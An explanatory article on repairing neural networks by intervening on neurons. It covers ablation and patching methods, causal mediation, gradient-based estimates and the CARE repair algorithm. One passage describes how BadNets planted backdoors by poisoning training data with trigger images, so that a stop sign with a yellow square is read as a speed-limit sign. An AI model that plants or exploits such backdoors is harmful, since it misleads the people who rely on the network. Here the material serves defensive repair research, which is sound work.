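# Causality-based neural network repair using interventions on neurons

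## Why a neuron active during failures need not cause them

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network to remove a specified failure while keeping its other behaviour the same. The aim comes from software debugging, but a network has no faulty line of code to correct. Its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training, so many repair methods begin by choosing a small part of the network to change. Causality-based methods choose this part by experiment. They force a neuron to a value, recompute the network's output, and measure how much of the failure goes away. An older approach looks for neurons that are unusually active when the network fails, but some of these neurons may contribute nothing to the failure.

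A neuron is a small computing unit. In the usual arrangement, which Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, describe, neurons sit in layers, and each one combines the outputs of the layer before it and passes a single number on to the next. With inputs x1 to xn, a neuron computes

h = f(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b)

The weights w and the bias b are learned during training, and f is a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which outputs its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. The result h is the neuron's activation. Unlike the weights, which stay the same for every input, the activation changes with the input. This matters because the experiments act on activations, while most repairs change weights.

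*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Bing Sun, Jun Sun and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the repair problem and presents a method, CARE, that ranks neurons by causal effect and adjusts their weights by search. Given a network N that violates a property φ, the task is to construct a network M that satisfies φ and keeps the "semantic distance" as small as possible. This distance, P(N(x) ≠ M(x)), is the probability that the two networks give different predictions on the same input. The paper's experiments instead use the difference in accuracy between N and M, which is a looser standard. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right on 88% of inputs both before and after repair. The accuracy difference is zero, but if the two sets of errors do not overlap, the networks disagree on 24% of inputs.

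The more recent *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Xinyu Sun, Tingyu Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds instead of minimising a distance. The measured violation must fall to τ or below, and accuracy on clean data may drop by at most ε. This formulation has the same limitation, because accuracy measures how many answers are right and not which ones.

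The obvious alternative to repair is to retrain the network with more data. Bing Sun and colleagues accept that retraining is natural and often effective, but object that it can be expensive and is not guaranteed to remove the unwanted behaviour.

### The failures that repair methods target

Three kinds of failure recur in the experiments. One is unfair prediction. Bing Sun and colleagues call a network fair if the probability of each prediction differs by no more than a constant ξ between groups that a protected feature such as gender, age or race defines:

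|P(Y = l | F = fi) − P(Y = l | F = fj)| ≤ ξ

One network, trained on the Census Income dataset, predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its rate of favourable predictions differed by 1.3 percentage points between women and men, exceeding the researchers' 1-point limit, which they call probably too strict for real applications. A credit-scoring network in the same experiments had a gap of 6.59 points by age. This definition of fairness compares rates between groups regardless of whether the predictions are correct, so where the groups differ in the training data, a repair may have to reduce accuracy to satisfy it.

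A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network during training. The network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. In the *BadNets* (2017) experiments, researchers planted backdoors by adding images with a trigger and a false label to the training data. One of the resulting networks recognised US traffic signs with 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. With a small yellow square on the sign, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The usual measure of this failure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that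 the network assigns to the attacker's target class.

The remaining failure is the violation of a safety property, and the standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with neural networks under 3 megabytes in size. There are 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons in six layers. *Reluplex* (2017) describes each network as taking five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scoring five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

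Reluplex is a program that either proves that a network satisfies a property or finds an input that violates it. One property, φ8, requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" or repeat "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither. Another property, φ2, requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but these were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Bing Sun and colleagues nonetheless used φ2 as one of their three safety targets. A repair algorithm removes violations of a written property, and people have to judge separately whether violating the property is a real fault.

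### Localization, then modification

Most methods in this field work in two stages. Localization chooses the neurons or weights to change, and modification changes them. The split is mostly for computational reasons. Even a fairly small network can have thousands of weights, and the networks that Bing Sun and colleagues repaired ranged from 139 neurons to 107,595. Searching over every weight at once would be slow and could damage correct behaviour in many ways. The search algorithm that Xinyu Sun and colleagues use also tracks how the weights vary together, which is feasible only after localization has cut the candidates to a manageable number.

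Xinyu Sun and colleagues classify modification methods into several groups. Some search for better weights by trial and error. Others turn the repair into mathematical constraints and solve them, which gives provable results but scales poorly. A further group alters the flow of information, for instance by freezing the outputs of faulty neurons. In a two-stage method, errors in localization carry over into modification. If the chosen neurons have no influence on the failure, the search may use all its allotted compute on weights that barely matter, or find a fix only by disrupting something else the network does.

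### What a suspiciousness score measures

A suspiciousness score ranks neurons by how strongly their activity is associated with failing rather than passing inputs. Eniser and colleagues adapted such scores from software testing, where they rank the lines of a program. They run the network on a test set and count, for each neuron, the failing inputs on which it was active (AF), the passing inputs on which it was active (AP), and the failing inputs on which it was inactive (IF). "Active" means that the activation exceeds a chosen threshold. One of their formulas, called Ochiai, is

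score = AF / √((AF + IF) × (AF + AP))

If 50 of 1,000 test inputs fail, a neuron that is active on 40 of the failures and 60 of the passing inputs scores 40 / √(50 × 100), or about 0.57. A neuron that is active on every failure and no passing input scores 1, the maximum. The formula uses only counts of how often neuron activity and test outcomes occur together, and Eniser and colleagues describe the measures as capturing correlations between a neuron's behaviour and the pattern of failures.

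Software engineers had already encountered this approach's weakness. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, point out that a correct statement can look suspicious because a faulty statement controls whether it runs. In a real bug they describe from Google's Closure Compiler, a programmer had written "<" instead of "≤", and two of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other variables and conditions, including all those inside the branch it controlled, ranking it 17th. A method that corrected for the influence of one statement on another ranked the faulty condition first among the conditions and fifth overall. Küçük and colleagues then removed only the part of the correction that adjusted a correct loop condition's score for the faulty condition. The correct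 condition's score rose from 0.001 to 0.01, and it ranked above the faulty one.

According to *ACDC* (2017), Baah, Podgurski and Harrold were the first to apply causal inference to locating software faults, and their estimates located faults significantly better than correlation-based scores across 168 faulty versions of nine programs. In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) extend the criticism of correlation-based methods to neural networks. They argue that conventional remedies such as fine-tuning and weight pruning rely on statistical correlations and often produce fixes that do not generalise. Their short survey compares methods only qualitatively and lists the lack of standard benchmarks among the field's open problems. The argument can reasonably be expected to carry over from software, but it still needs testing on networks.

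Backdoors are a neural counterpart to the compiler example. In the traffic-sign networks, *BadNets* identified three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that detect visual features) that were active if and only if the trigger was in the image. But this observation came from a plot of average activations, and a neuron that responds to the trigger without affecting the chosen class would look the same in that plot.

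### A network as a structural causal model

Separating the two cases requires knowing which variables depend on which. A structural causal model describes these dependencies with functions that compute each variable from its direct causes. The computation starts from variables set outside the model, whose values follow a probability distribution. For most subjects, such as the effect of a drug or a tax, researchers have to infer the functions from data or assume them, but a neural network's functions are already specified.

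Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove that every feed-forward network, meaning one in which signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, corresponds to such a model. The proof is short. Each neuron's value is a function of the neurons in the previous layer, the input neurons are functions of outside variables, and this is what the definition asks for. (Networks with feedback loops first need unfolding over time.) Bing Sun and colleagues extend the result to convolutional networks, the kind that most image classifiers use. For a network with two hidden layers, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes the model as

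H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of the hidden layers and Y is the output. The only randomness lies in which input X turns up. Once the input is fixed, so is everything else.

An intervention, written do(h = b), replaces the function that computes neuron h with the constant b. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call this a hard intervention in *Causal Abstraction*. All other functions stay the same, and the network runs forward as usual, so neurons upstream of h keep their values and those downstream change only if they depend on h. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the intervention deletes every arrow that points into h.

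Forcing a variable to a value differs from observing that it has that value. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but they would learn nothing about the season by turning it on themselves. For a neuron, the corresponding quantities are E[y | do(h = b)], the average output when an experimenter sets h to b on every input, and E[y | h = b], the average output over the inputs on which h equals b without intervention. A suspiciousness score, like the second quantity, is based on observed activations.

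### Two neurons with the same score

A network with three neurons is enough to show the two quantities coming apart. Let an upstream unit u equal 1 on every failing input and 0 on every passing one. It drives two neurons equally, so that h1 = u and h2 = u. The output is

y = 2·h1 + 0·h2

and the network fails whenever y exceeds 1. Both h1 and h2 are active on all the failures and on none of the passing inputs. Both have an Ochiai score of 1, and since their activations are identical on every input, no other formula that uses only activations and test results could rank one above the other. Interventions give different results for the two neurons:

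| | Output on passing inputs (u = 0) | Output on failing inputs (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 2 |
| do(h1 = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| do(h2 = 0) | 0 | 2 |

Setting h1 to 0 removes the failure. Setting h2 to 0 has no effect, because the weight from h2 to the output is zero. The observed difference in average output, E[y | h2 = 1] − E[y | h2 = 0], is 2, while the difference under intervention, E[y | do(h2 = 1)] − E[y | do(h2 = 0)], is 0. The observed difference comes entirely from the path h2 ← u → h1 → y, where u is a shared cause of h2 and h1. Küçük and colleagues call such a route a backdoor path (unrelated to backdoor attacks) and the bias it creates confounding. The intervention do(h2 = 0) removes the false association by deleting the arrow from u to h2.

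In a fully connected network, every neuron in a layer receives signals from every neuron in the previous layer, so any two neurons in the same layer can share all their direct causes. Shared upstream causes should therefore produce associations between neurons almost everywhere.

The choice of neuron also affects the network's correct behaviour. Suppose this behaviour depends on a second output, z = h2. Setting h2 to 0 destroys z and leaves the failure in place. Setting u to 0 removes the failure, since u is also a cause of it, but destroys z. Only the intervention on h1 removes the failure and preserves z. A causal test may find several causes along one chain, so a repair method still has to compare how intervening on each one affects the rest of the network.

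Eniser and colleagues checked their rankings by altering correctly classified images to raise the activations of the suspicious neurons, and found that the altered images could make the network err. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to whole pathways of neurons. On average, the network misclassified 96.75% of the images made with their best method, against 89.90% for the best version of DeepFault. But a change to an image can alter every neuron at once. In the three-neuron network, the only way to raise h2 through the input is to raise u, which also raises h1, and the network fails. So h2 would pass this test perfectly even though it is harmless. The high percentages are good evidence that the altered images provoke errors, but much weaker evidence that the selected neurons cause them.

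A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one nudges a neuron's activation, so it seems mistaken to group gradient-based localization with statistical correlation, as Bing Sun and colleagues do. In the example, the gradient of y is 0 with respect to h2 and 2 with respect to h1, so gradients rank the two neurons correctly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the gradient as a special case of a causal effect, in which the forced value is a tiny step from the actual one. Because the step is tiny, the gradient is zero wherever the network's response is flat, as it is for a ReLU whose input is well below zero, even if a larger change would alter the output a good deal. Interventions and gradients therefore differ in the size of the change they consider, not in whether they are confounded.

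### Why the interventions can be exact

In most sciences nobody can make the comparison in the table. A patient either takes a drug or does not, and the doctor never observes what would have happened otherwise. Küçük and colleagues cite this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that at most one of an individual's possible outcomes is ever observed. A randomized trial compares groups instead, which gives an average effect but not the effect on each individual. Economists often cannot randomize at all. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that data alone give the distribution of an outcome when a variable happened to take some value, whereas economists want the distribution that would follow from setting the variable to that value. Inferring the second from the first requires assumptions about which variables cause which.

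An experimenter can run a network twice on the same input, once untouched and once with the neuron forced to b. Because the weights stay the same and no hidden variable drifts between the runs, the difference in output is the causal effect of that intervention on that input. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, noting that researchers can measure and manipulate the variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision. According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), experimenters have far more control over artificial networks than over even the simplest organisms, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. A researcher with this much control cannot blame uncontrolled outside factors for a result that the explanation fails to cover.

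The exactness holds only for the inputs that the experimenter runs. An average over a thousand test images is only an estimate for other images, with the usual sampling error. If the test set lacks inputs on which the network fails, the result will be precise but won't measure the neuron's effect on those failures. Even with suitable inputs, the result depends on the value chosen for b, and an average can hide effects that point in opposite directions on different inputs. Neurons also interact, so one may make up for the loss of another. Finally, forcing an activation during a test differs from permanently changing the network's weights to repair it.

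## Kinds of intervention and the effects they measure

An intervention do(h = b) needs a value for b, and the choice affects both the size of the measured effect and its meaning. Consider a neuron that outputs 4 on half of a network's inputs and 6 on the other half, so that later layers can use it to tell the two groups apart. An experimenter can replace its activation in several ways:

| Intervention | Value of b on input x | In this example |
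|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average activation over a dataset | 5 |
| Resample ablation | the activation on another input, drawn at random | 4 or 6, at random |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that changes the network's predictions least | depends on the later layers |
| Patching from a matched input | the activation on an input chosen to differ from x in one respect | 4 or 6, depending on the matched input |

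Most research on these choices comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal parts of a network produce its behaviour. Experiments in this field often replace the output of a whole layer or of an attention head, which moves information between words in a language model. The procedure is the same for a neuron, but the numerical results may not apply to neurons.

### Removing a neuron's information

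Zero ablation shows how the network behaves when a neuron sends nothing to later layers. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 whenever it is inactive, so this is an ordinary state for many neurons. But the neuron in the table never outputs less than 4, so later layers have never received a 0 from it. A large change in the network's output may only reflect their poor response to an unfamiliar value. Mueller (2024) writes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally do not consider zero ablation principled unless a unit's default value is 0.

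Mean ablation keeps the neuron's average contribution but removes its variation between inputs, so it measures how much the network relies on that variation. The mean is usually closer than 0 to the neuron's normal outputs, but it can still be a value the neuron never produces, such as 5 for a neuron that outputs 4 and 6 equally often. The result also depends on which inputs are averaged. In the three-neuron network of the previous section, h1 was 1 on every failing input and 0 on every passing one, and the output was 2·h1. The mean of h1 over the failing inputs is 1, so replacing h1 with that mean changes nothing on those inputs, even though h1 causes every failure. Over a test set in which 50 of 1,000 inputs fail, the mean is 0.05, and the same ablation reduces the output on failing inputs from 2 to 0.1.

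Resample ablation shows what happens when the neuron carries information about the wrong input. Every replacement is a value the neuron really produces, but it may be inconsistent with the values of the other neurons, which still respond to the original input. Because the draw is random, the experimenter has to average over many draws.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the network's predictions. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never arose in training. A measure of the neuron's importance should capture deletion alone, and optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by using the constant

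a* = argmin over a of E[L(N(X; h = a), N(X))]

N(X) is the network's normal prediction, N(X; h = a) is its prediction with the neuron set to a, and the loss L measures the difference between the two. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant in small steps that reduce the loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 such steps and stops early if the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

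Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than optimal ablation. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. All four methods remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from the other three to spoofing. By this account, the replacement value caused nearly nine tenths of the loss that zero ablation produced for a typical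 component.

The loss in optimal ablation compares the ablated network with the original, including the original's mistakes, so on failing inputs the search finds the constant that best preserves the failure. For h1 that constant is 1, and the measured importance is zero. In repair, optimal ablation is better suited to measuring how much the network's correct behaviour depends on a neuron. Finding the cause of a failure requires a replacement value from a case where the failure is absent.

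### Patching from a matched input

Activation patching can supply such a value. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, stores the neuron's activation from one, and inserts it while the network processes the other. Ideally the inputs differ only in the feature under study. Mueller's example is a language model that reads "The manager" or "The managers", where the next word should be "is" or "are". If patching a neuron between the two shifts the model's preference, the neuron carries information about grammatical number that the model uses. (A variant called causal tracing uses random noise in place of a second meaningful input.)

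Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched a network that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies over time. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one module in its first block with that module's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's prediction changed to "vacuum cleaner". Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the prediction. The two recordings presumably differ in many ways, so the experiment shows where the network holds enough information to change its prediction, but not which feature of the sound matters.

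Some repair problems have natural pairs of inputs. For a backdoor, the experimenter can use the same image with and without the trigger, and for unfairness, two copies of an applicant's record that differ only in gender. But an aircraft encounter that violates a safety property has no obvious counterpart. Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs can be hard or impossible to construct for some tasks, and that choosing them is subjective. The method also preserves whatever the neuron encodes about features that both inputs share, so it cannot measure the neuron's full importance.

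### Activations that never occur together

An intervention may give every neuron a normal value but still create an abnormal combination. Suppose two neurons, h1 and h2, are always in the state (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a later unit computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), which is 0 in both states. Patching h1 = 1 into the second state gives (1, 1), and the unit outputs 1. If the unit contributes to the failure, the experiment measures an effect of h1 that never occurs in the unmodified network.

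Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this problem is hard to avoid. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre. With enough patches, some will leave the region of natural activations unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, meaning that each neuron can take any value in its range regardless of the others' values. This independence is unlikely because neurons in the same layer usually share causes, as explained in the previous section.

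Moving activations outside the region that natural inputs produce is harmless if the departure does not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an intervention flips the decision only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. In an extended version, the same intervention has no visible effect in one context but changes the predicted class in another, so an intervention that passes a test in one context may still be unsafe in another.

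*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score the answers of other models), checks for such activations automatically. For each component, it records the mean and covariance of the natural activations and flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the mean, measured on a multidimensional version of standard deviations. If the patch also produces at least 10% of the original difference in output, the library labels the divergence "pernicious". Such a check would miss the state (1, 1) if it were applied to one neuron at a time, because each value is ordinary on its own. A large effect from an unusual activation may still be genuine.

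If a repair will permanently hold a neuron at the tested value, the repaired network will enter the unusual states that value produces, so the experimenter needs to measure their consequences. But if the experiment only serves to explain the original failure, an effect that occurs only in those states is misleading.

### Average causal effect and cancellation

Once the experimenter has chosen how to intervene, the results from different inputs have to be combined. For a variable with two values, the average causal effect is E[y | do(h = 1)] − E[y | do(h = 0)]. A neuron's activation is continuous, so there is no single pair of values to compare. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead define the effect of each value α relative to a baseline:

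ACE(α) = E[y | do(h = α)] − baseline

baseline = the average of E[y | do(h = α)] over all α between the neuron's lowest and highest values

They state this for input neurons, but it also applies to hidden ones. Suppose a neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and forcing it to α gives an average output of 2α. The baseline is 10, so the average causal effect is −10 at α = 0, zero at α = 5 and +10 at α = 10. If a neuron doesn't influence the output for any input, its effect is zero at every α.

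The baseline treats all values in the range as equally likely, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues justify as the neutral choice when nothing is known about the interventions. But many ReLU neurons are inactive on most inputs, so the baseline may give a lot of weight to activations that seldom occur. The definition also allows a chosen reference value. With 0 as the reference, the effect of setting the example neuron to 10 becomes 20. CARE does not use a baseline.

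Measuring the average output at many values of α is slow because each value requires another pass through the data. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead approximate the average output from the averages and covariances of the input neurons, then fit a polynomial to predict the effect at values they did not test. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, a further shortcut reduced the time per computation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04 seconds.

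An average causal effect of zero does not show that a neuron is harmless. Suppose that y is an image classifier's score for a wrong answer, that h ranges from 0 to 1, and that a test set contains equal numbers of night and day images. At night y = 0.5 + 0.4h, and by day y = 0.5 − 0.4h:

| | Night images | Day images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(h = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| do(h = 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
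| Effect of raising h from 0 to 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The average output is 0.5 at every α, so the baseline is 0.5 and the average causal effect is zero at every α, even though h strongly affects every image. Averages can hide opposite effects in medicine too. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which alcohol increased the risk of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* for younger people and reduced it for older ones.

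If all the failures occur at night, averaging over only the failing inputs gives an effect of +0.4, which reveals h. But forcing h to 0 would then raise the wrong score on some day images from 0.1 to 0.5, and only a separate average over passing inputs would show this. If failures occur both at night and by day, averaging the absolute effects still identifies h as influential. This does not lead to a simple fix, because lowering h helps at night and raising it helps by day.

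### Total, direct and indirect effects

The average causal effect describes what a forced activation does, regardless of what would normally cause that activation. To explain a failure, it also helps to know how much of an input feature's effect, such as that of a backdoor trigger, passes through a given neuron. Causal mediation analysis separates this part of the effect from the rest. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin, which is the mediator, has its own effect on the disease.

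Write M(x) for the value that the mediator takes on input x, and Y(x, m) for the output when the input is x and the experimenter forces the mediator to m. When the input changes from x0 to x1, Pearl's three effects are

total effect = E[Y(x1, M(x1))] − E[Y(x0, M(x0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x0, M(x0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(x0, M(x1))] − E[Y(x0, M(x0))]

To measure the direct effect, patients receive the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. To measure the indirect effect, they go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Doctors can rarely run this experiment, but activation patching is the equivalent for a neural network.

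Ablation with a fixed constant corresponds to what Pearl calls a controlled effect, in which the experimenter picks the mediator's value instead of using the value it would have had on another input. Pearl shows that indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding the mediator constant cannot stop the input from acting through other routes.

In linear models the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. To see what happens otherwise, let

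m = x, y = x + m + x·m

and let x go from 0 to 1. The experimenter can produce four states:

| | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 3 |

The total effect is 3 − 0 = 3. The direct effect changes x while m stays at 0, and equals 1. The indirect effect changes m while x stays at 0, and also equals 1. The remaining 1 comes from the product x·m, which contributes only when both are 1. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula for this remainder, which epidemiologists call mediated interaction:

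Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x0, M(x1)) − Y(x1, M(x0)) + Y(x0, M(x0)) = 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that this term can carry important clinical information, although statisticians often treat it as a nuisance.

It also makes the direction of patching important. Let x = 0 be a passing input and x = 1 a failing one. Inserting the failing value of m into the passing run raises the output by 1. Inserting the passing value into the failing run lowers the output from 3 to 1, a change of 2 that includes the interaction. The second experiment is closer to a repair because it measures how much of an existing failure disappears when the neuron behaves normally.

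Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined how often the two directions disagree. They ranked the attention heads of several language models by each measure and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On a task where the matched sentences differ in one word, singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. With less similar pairs it fell as low as 0.15 in one model and 0.10 in another. (They reserve the name "natural indirect effect" for the measure that includes the interaction, and call Pearl's version the "pure indirect effect", so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

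*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used Pearl's definitions to study gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues define an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron's activation to its value for "man".

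They repeated this for 2,873 sentences about 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, patching the top 4% of neurons together matched the effect of patching all of them, which was 112.3. But the effects of patching neurons one at a time added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap may come from the scale of measurement. If each of 100 neurons independently raised the ratio by 5%, the separate effects would add up to 5, while the joint effect would be 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. But the researchers report that their results hold under other measures of bias, so scale may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a neuron's individual score is a poor guide to what it contributes when a repair changes many neurons at once.

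### Gradients as very small interventions

All these experiments require at least one extra run of the network for each neuron. Gradients are much cheaper, because a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every neuron at once. The previous section described the gradient as the effect of a tiny intervention, which in symbols is

∂y/∂h = the limit, as ε approaches 0, of [y under do(h = h(x) + ε) − y] / ε

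where h(x) is the neuron's normal activation on input x. Li and Janson call this measure inherently local, even when researchers average it over many inputs.

A saturated unit shows the consequence. Let

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h)

so that y equals h until h reaches 1 and stays at 1 from then on. Suppose that the network fails when y exceeds 0.5, and that h = 3 on a failing input. The gradient is 0, since a small change in h leaves y at 1. Forcing h to 0 lowers y to 0 and removes the failure, so a gradient-based ranking would put this neuron last even though it controls the failure completely. The opposite error is also possible. At h = 0.9 the gradient is 1, which suggests that raising h to 3 would add 2.1 to the output, but the true increase is 0.1.

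Integrated gradients can correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual value. In the first case, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this average by the distance, 3, gives 1, which is the effect of the full intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) interprets the method as an average of the effects of many tiny interventions.

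With several variables, the result also depends on how the others change along the path. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example y = a·b with a baseline of 2 for both variables. When a = 3, integrated gradients assigns about 3.5 to a if b = 5 and about 51 if b = 100. They consider this misleading because a has the same value in both cases. Their objection makes sense for someone who wants one average effect for a, but less so for someone who wants to explain a particular failure, since raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b = 5 and 100 when b = 100.

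### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate what activation patching would show. If h is the neuron's activation on the original input and h′ its activation on the matched one, the estimate is

change in y ≈ ∂y/∂h × (h′ − h)

This is a first-order approximation, which assumes the slope stays constant from h to h′. According to Cirillo and colleagues, it takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however many components there are. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, so testing every neuron in the largest network that Bing Sun and colleagues repaired would take 107,595 runs per pair of inputs.

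The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact scores for connections between components in a language model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores and tended to be about twice as large as the exact scores.

Saturation is a particular problem in attention heads, which use a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.001. Raising its score by 6.9 increases the weight to about 0.5, but a linear approximation, which extends the slope at the starting point, predicts an increase of only about 0.007. A component that acts by raising this score would therefore seem unimportant. *AtP* (2024) found many such false negatives and reduced them by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear approximation only for the rest of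 the network.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes, to reduce the remaining error. For y = h² and a patch from h = 1 to h = 3, the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, and the second-order term adds the missing 4 to give the true change of 8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients taken halfway between the two activations give estimates close to the exact effect at the network's readout. The slope of h² at h = 2 is 4, so this method also gives 4 × 2 = 8. Neither correction helps with the saturated unit above. Its response is completely flat at h = 3, so the second-order term is zero, and it is also flat at h = 1.5, halfway to 0, so the gradient there is zero too.

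A more direct remedy is to measure the components with the largest errors exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts. A component's error on a separate set of calibration prompts predicted its error on the test prompts well, so researchers can identify the unreliable components in advance. For repair, the calibration inputs would have to include ones on which the network fails, since a neuron may be saturated only on those.

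## CARE: ranking neurons by average causal effect and adjusting their weights

CARE forces each hidden neuron to a chosen value in turn, measures how badly the network behaves on average, and then adjusts the weights of the neurons with the highest scores. Bing Sun and colleagues limit it to changing existing weights, so it never adds or removes neurons. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Check whether the network satisfies the property, and stop if it does.
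2. For every hidden neuron h, force h to a value β on a sample of inputs and average the resulting misbehaviour.
3. Sort the neurons by this average and select the top 10%.
4. Search for new weights for the selected neurons, checking the property after each round. Stop when a candidate network satisfies it, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 rounds.
5. Measure the accuracy of the result. If it has fallen by more than 3%, report an error, so that the user can try again with a setting that favours accuracy.
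6. Check the property once more, and return the new network if it passes.

CARE relies on existing tools for the property checks. The fairness tool, for example, learns a simplified probabilistic model of the network (a Markov chain) and compares the rates of favourable predictions between groups. A network counts as free of a backdoor, or as safe, if its measured failure rate is below a chosen threshold ξ. A network can pass these "verification" checks and still fail on some inputs.

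### The score for each neuron

CARE's score for neuron h is

E[y | do(h = β)]

where y measures the misbehaviour. The search in step 4 uses a separate measure, which Bing Sun and colleagues call "undesirable behavior":

| Task | Outcome y, for ranking neurons | Undesired behaviour, for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Absolute difference in the favourable class's score between two records that differ only in the protected feature | Share of such pairs that get different predictions |
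| Backdoor | Score for the attacker's target class | Attack success rate |
| Safety | Score for the desired class | Share of sampled inputs that violate the property |

The outcomes in the middle column change gradually, so they can show a neuron's effect even when it is too small to change a prediction. The safety outcome looks inverted, because a high score for the desired class sounds like good behaviour. This outcome makes sense if lower scores are better, as in the original ACAS Xu networks, but the paper does not explain the choice.

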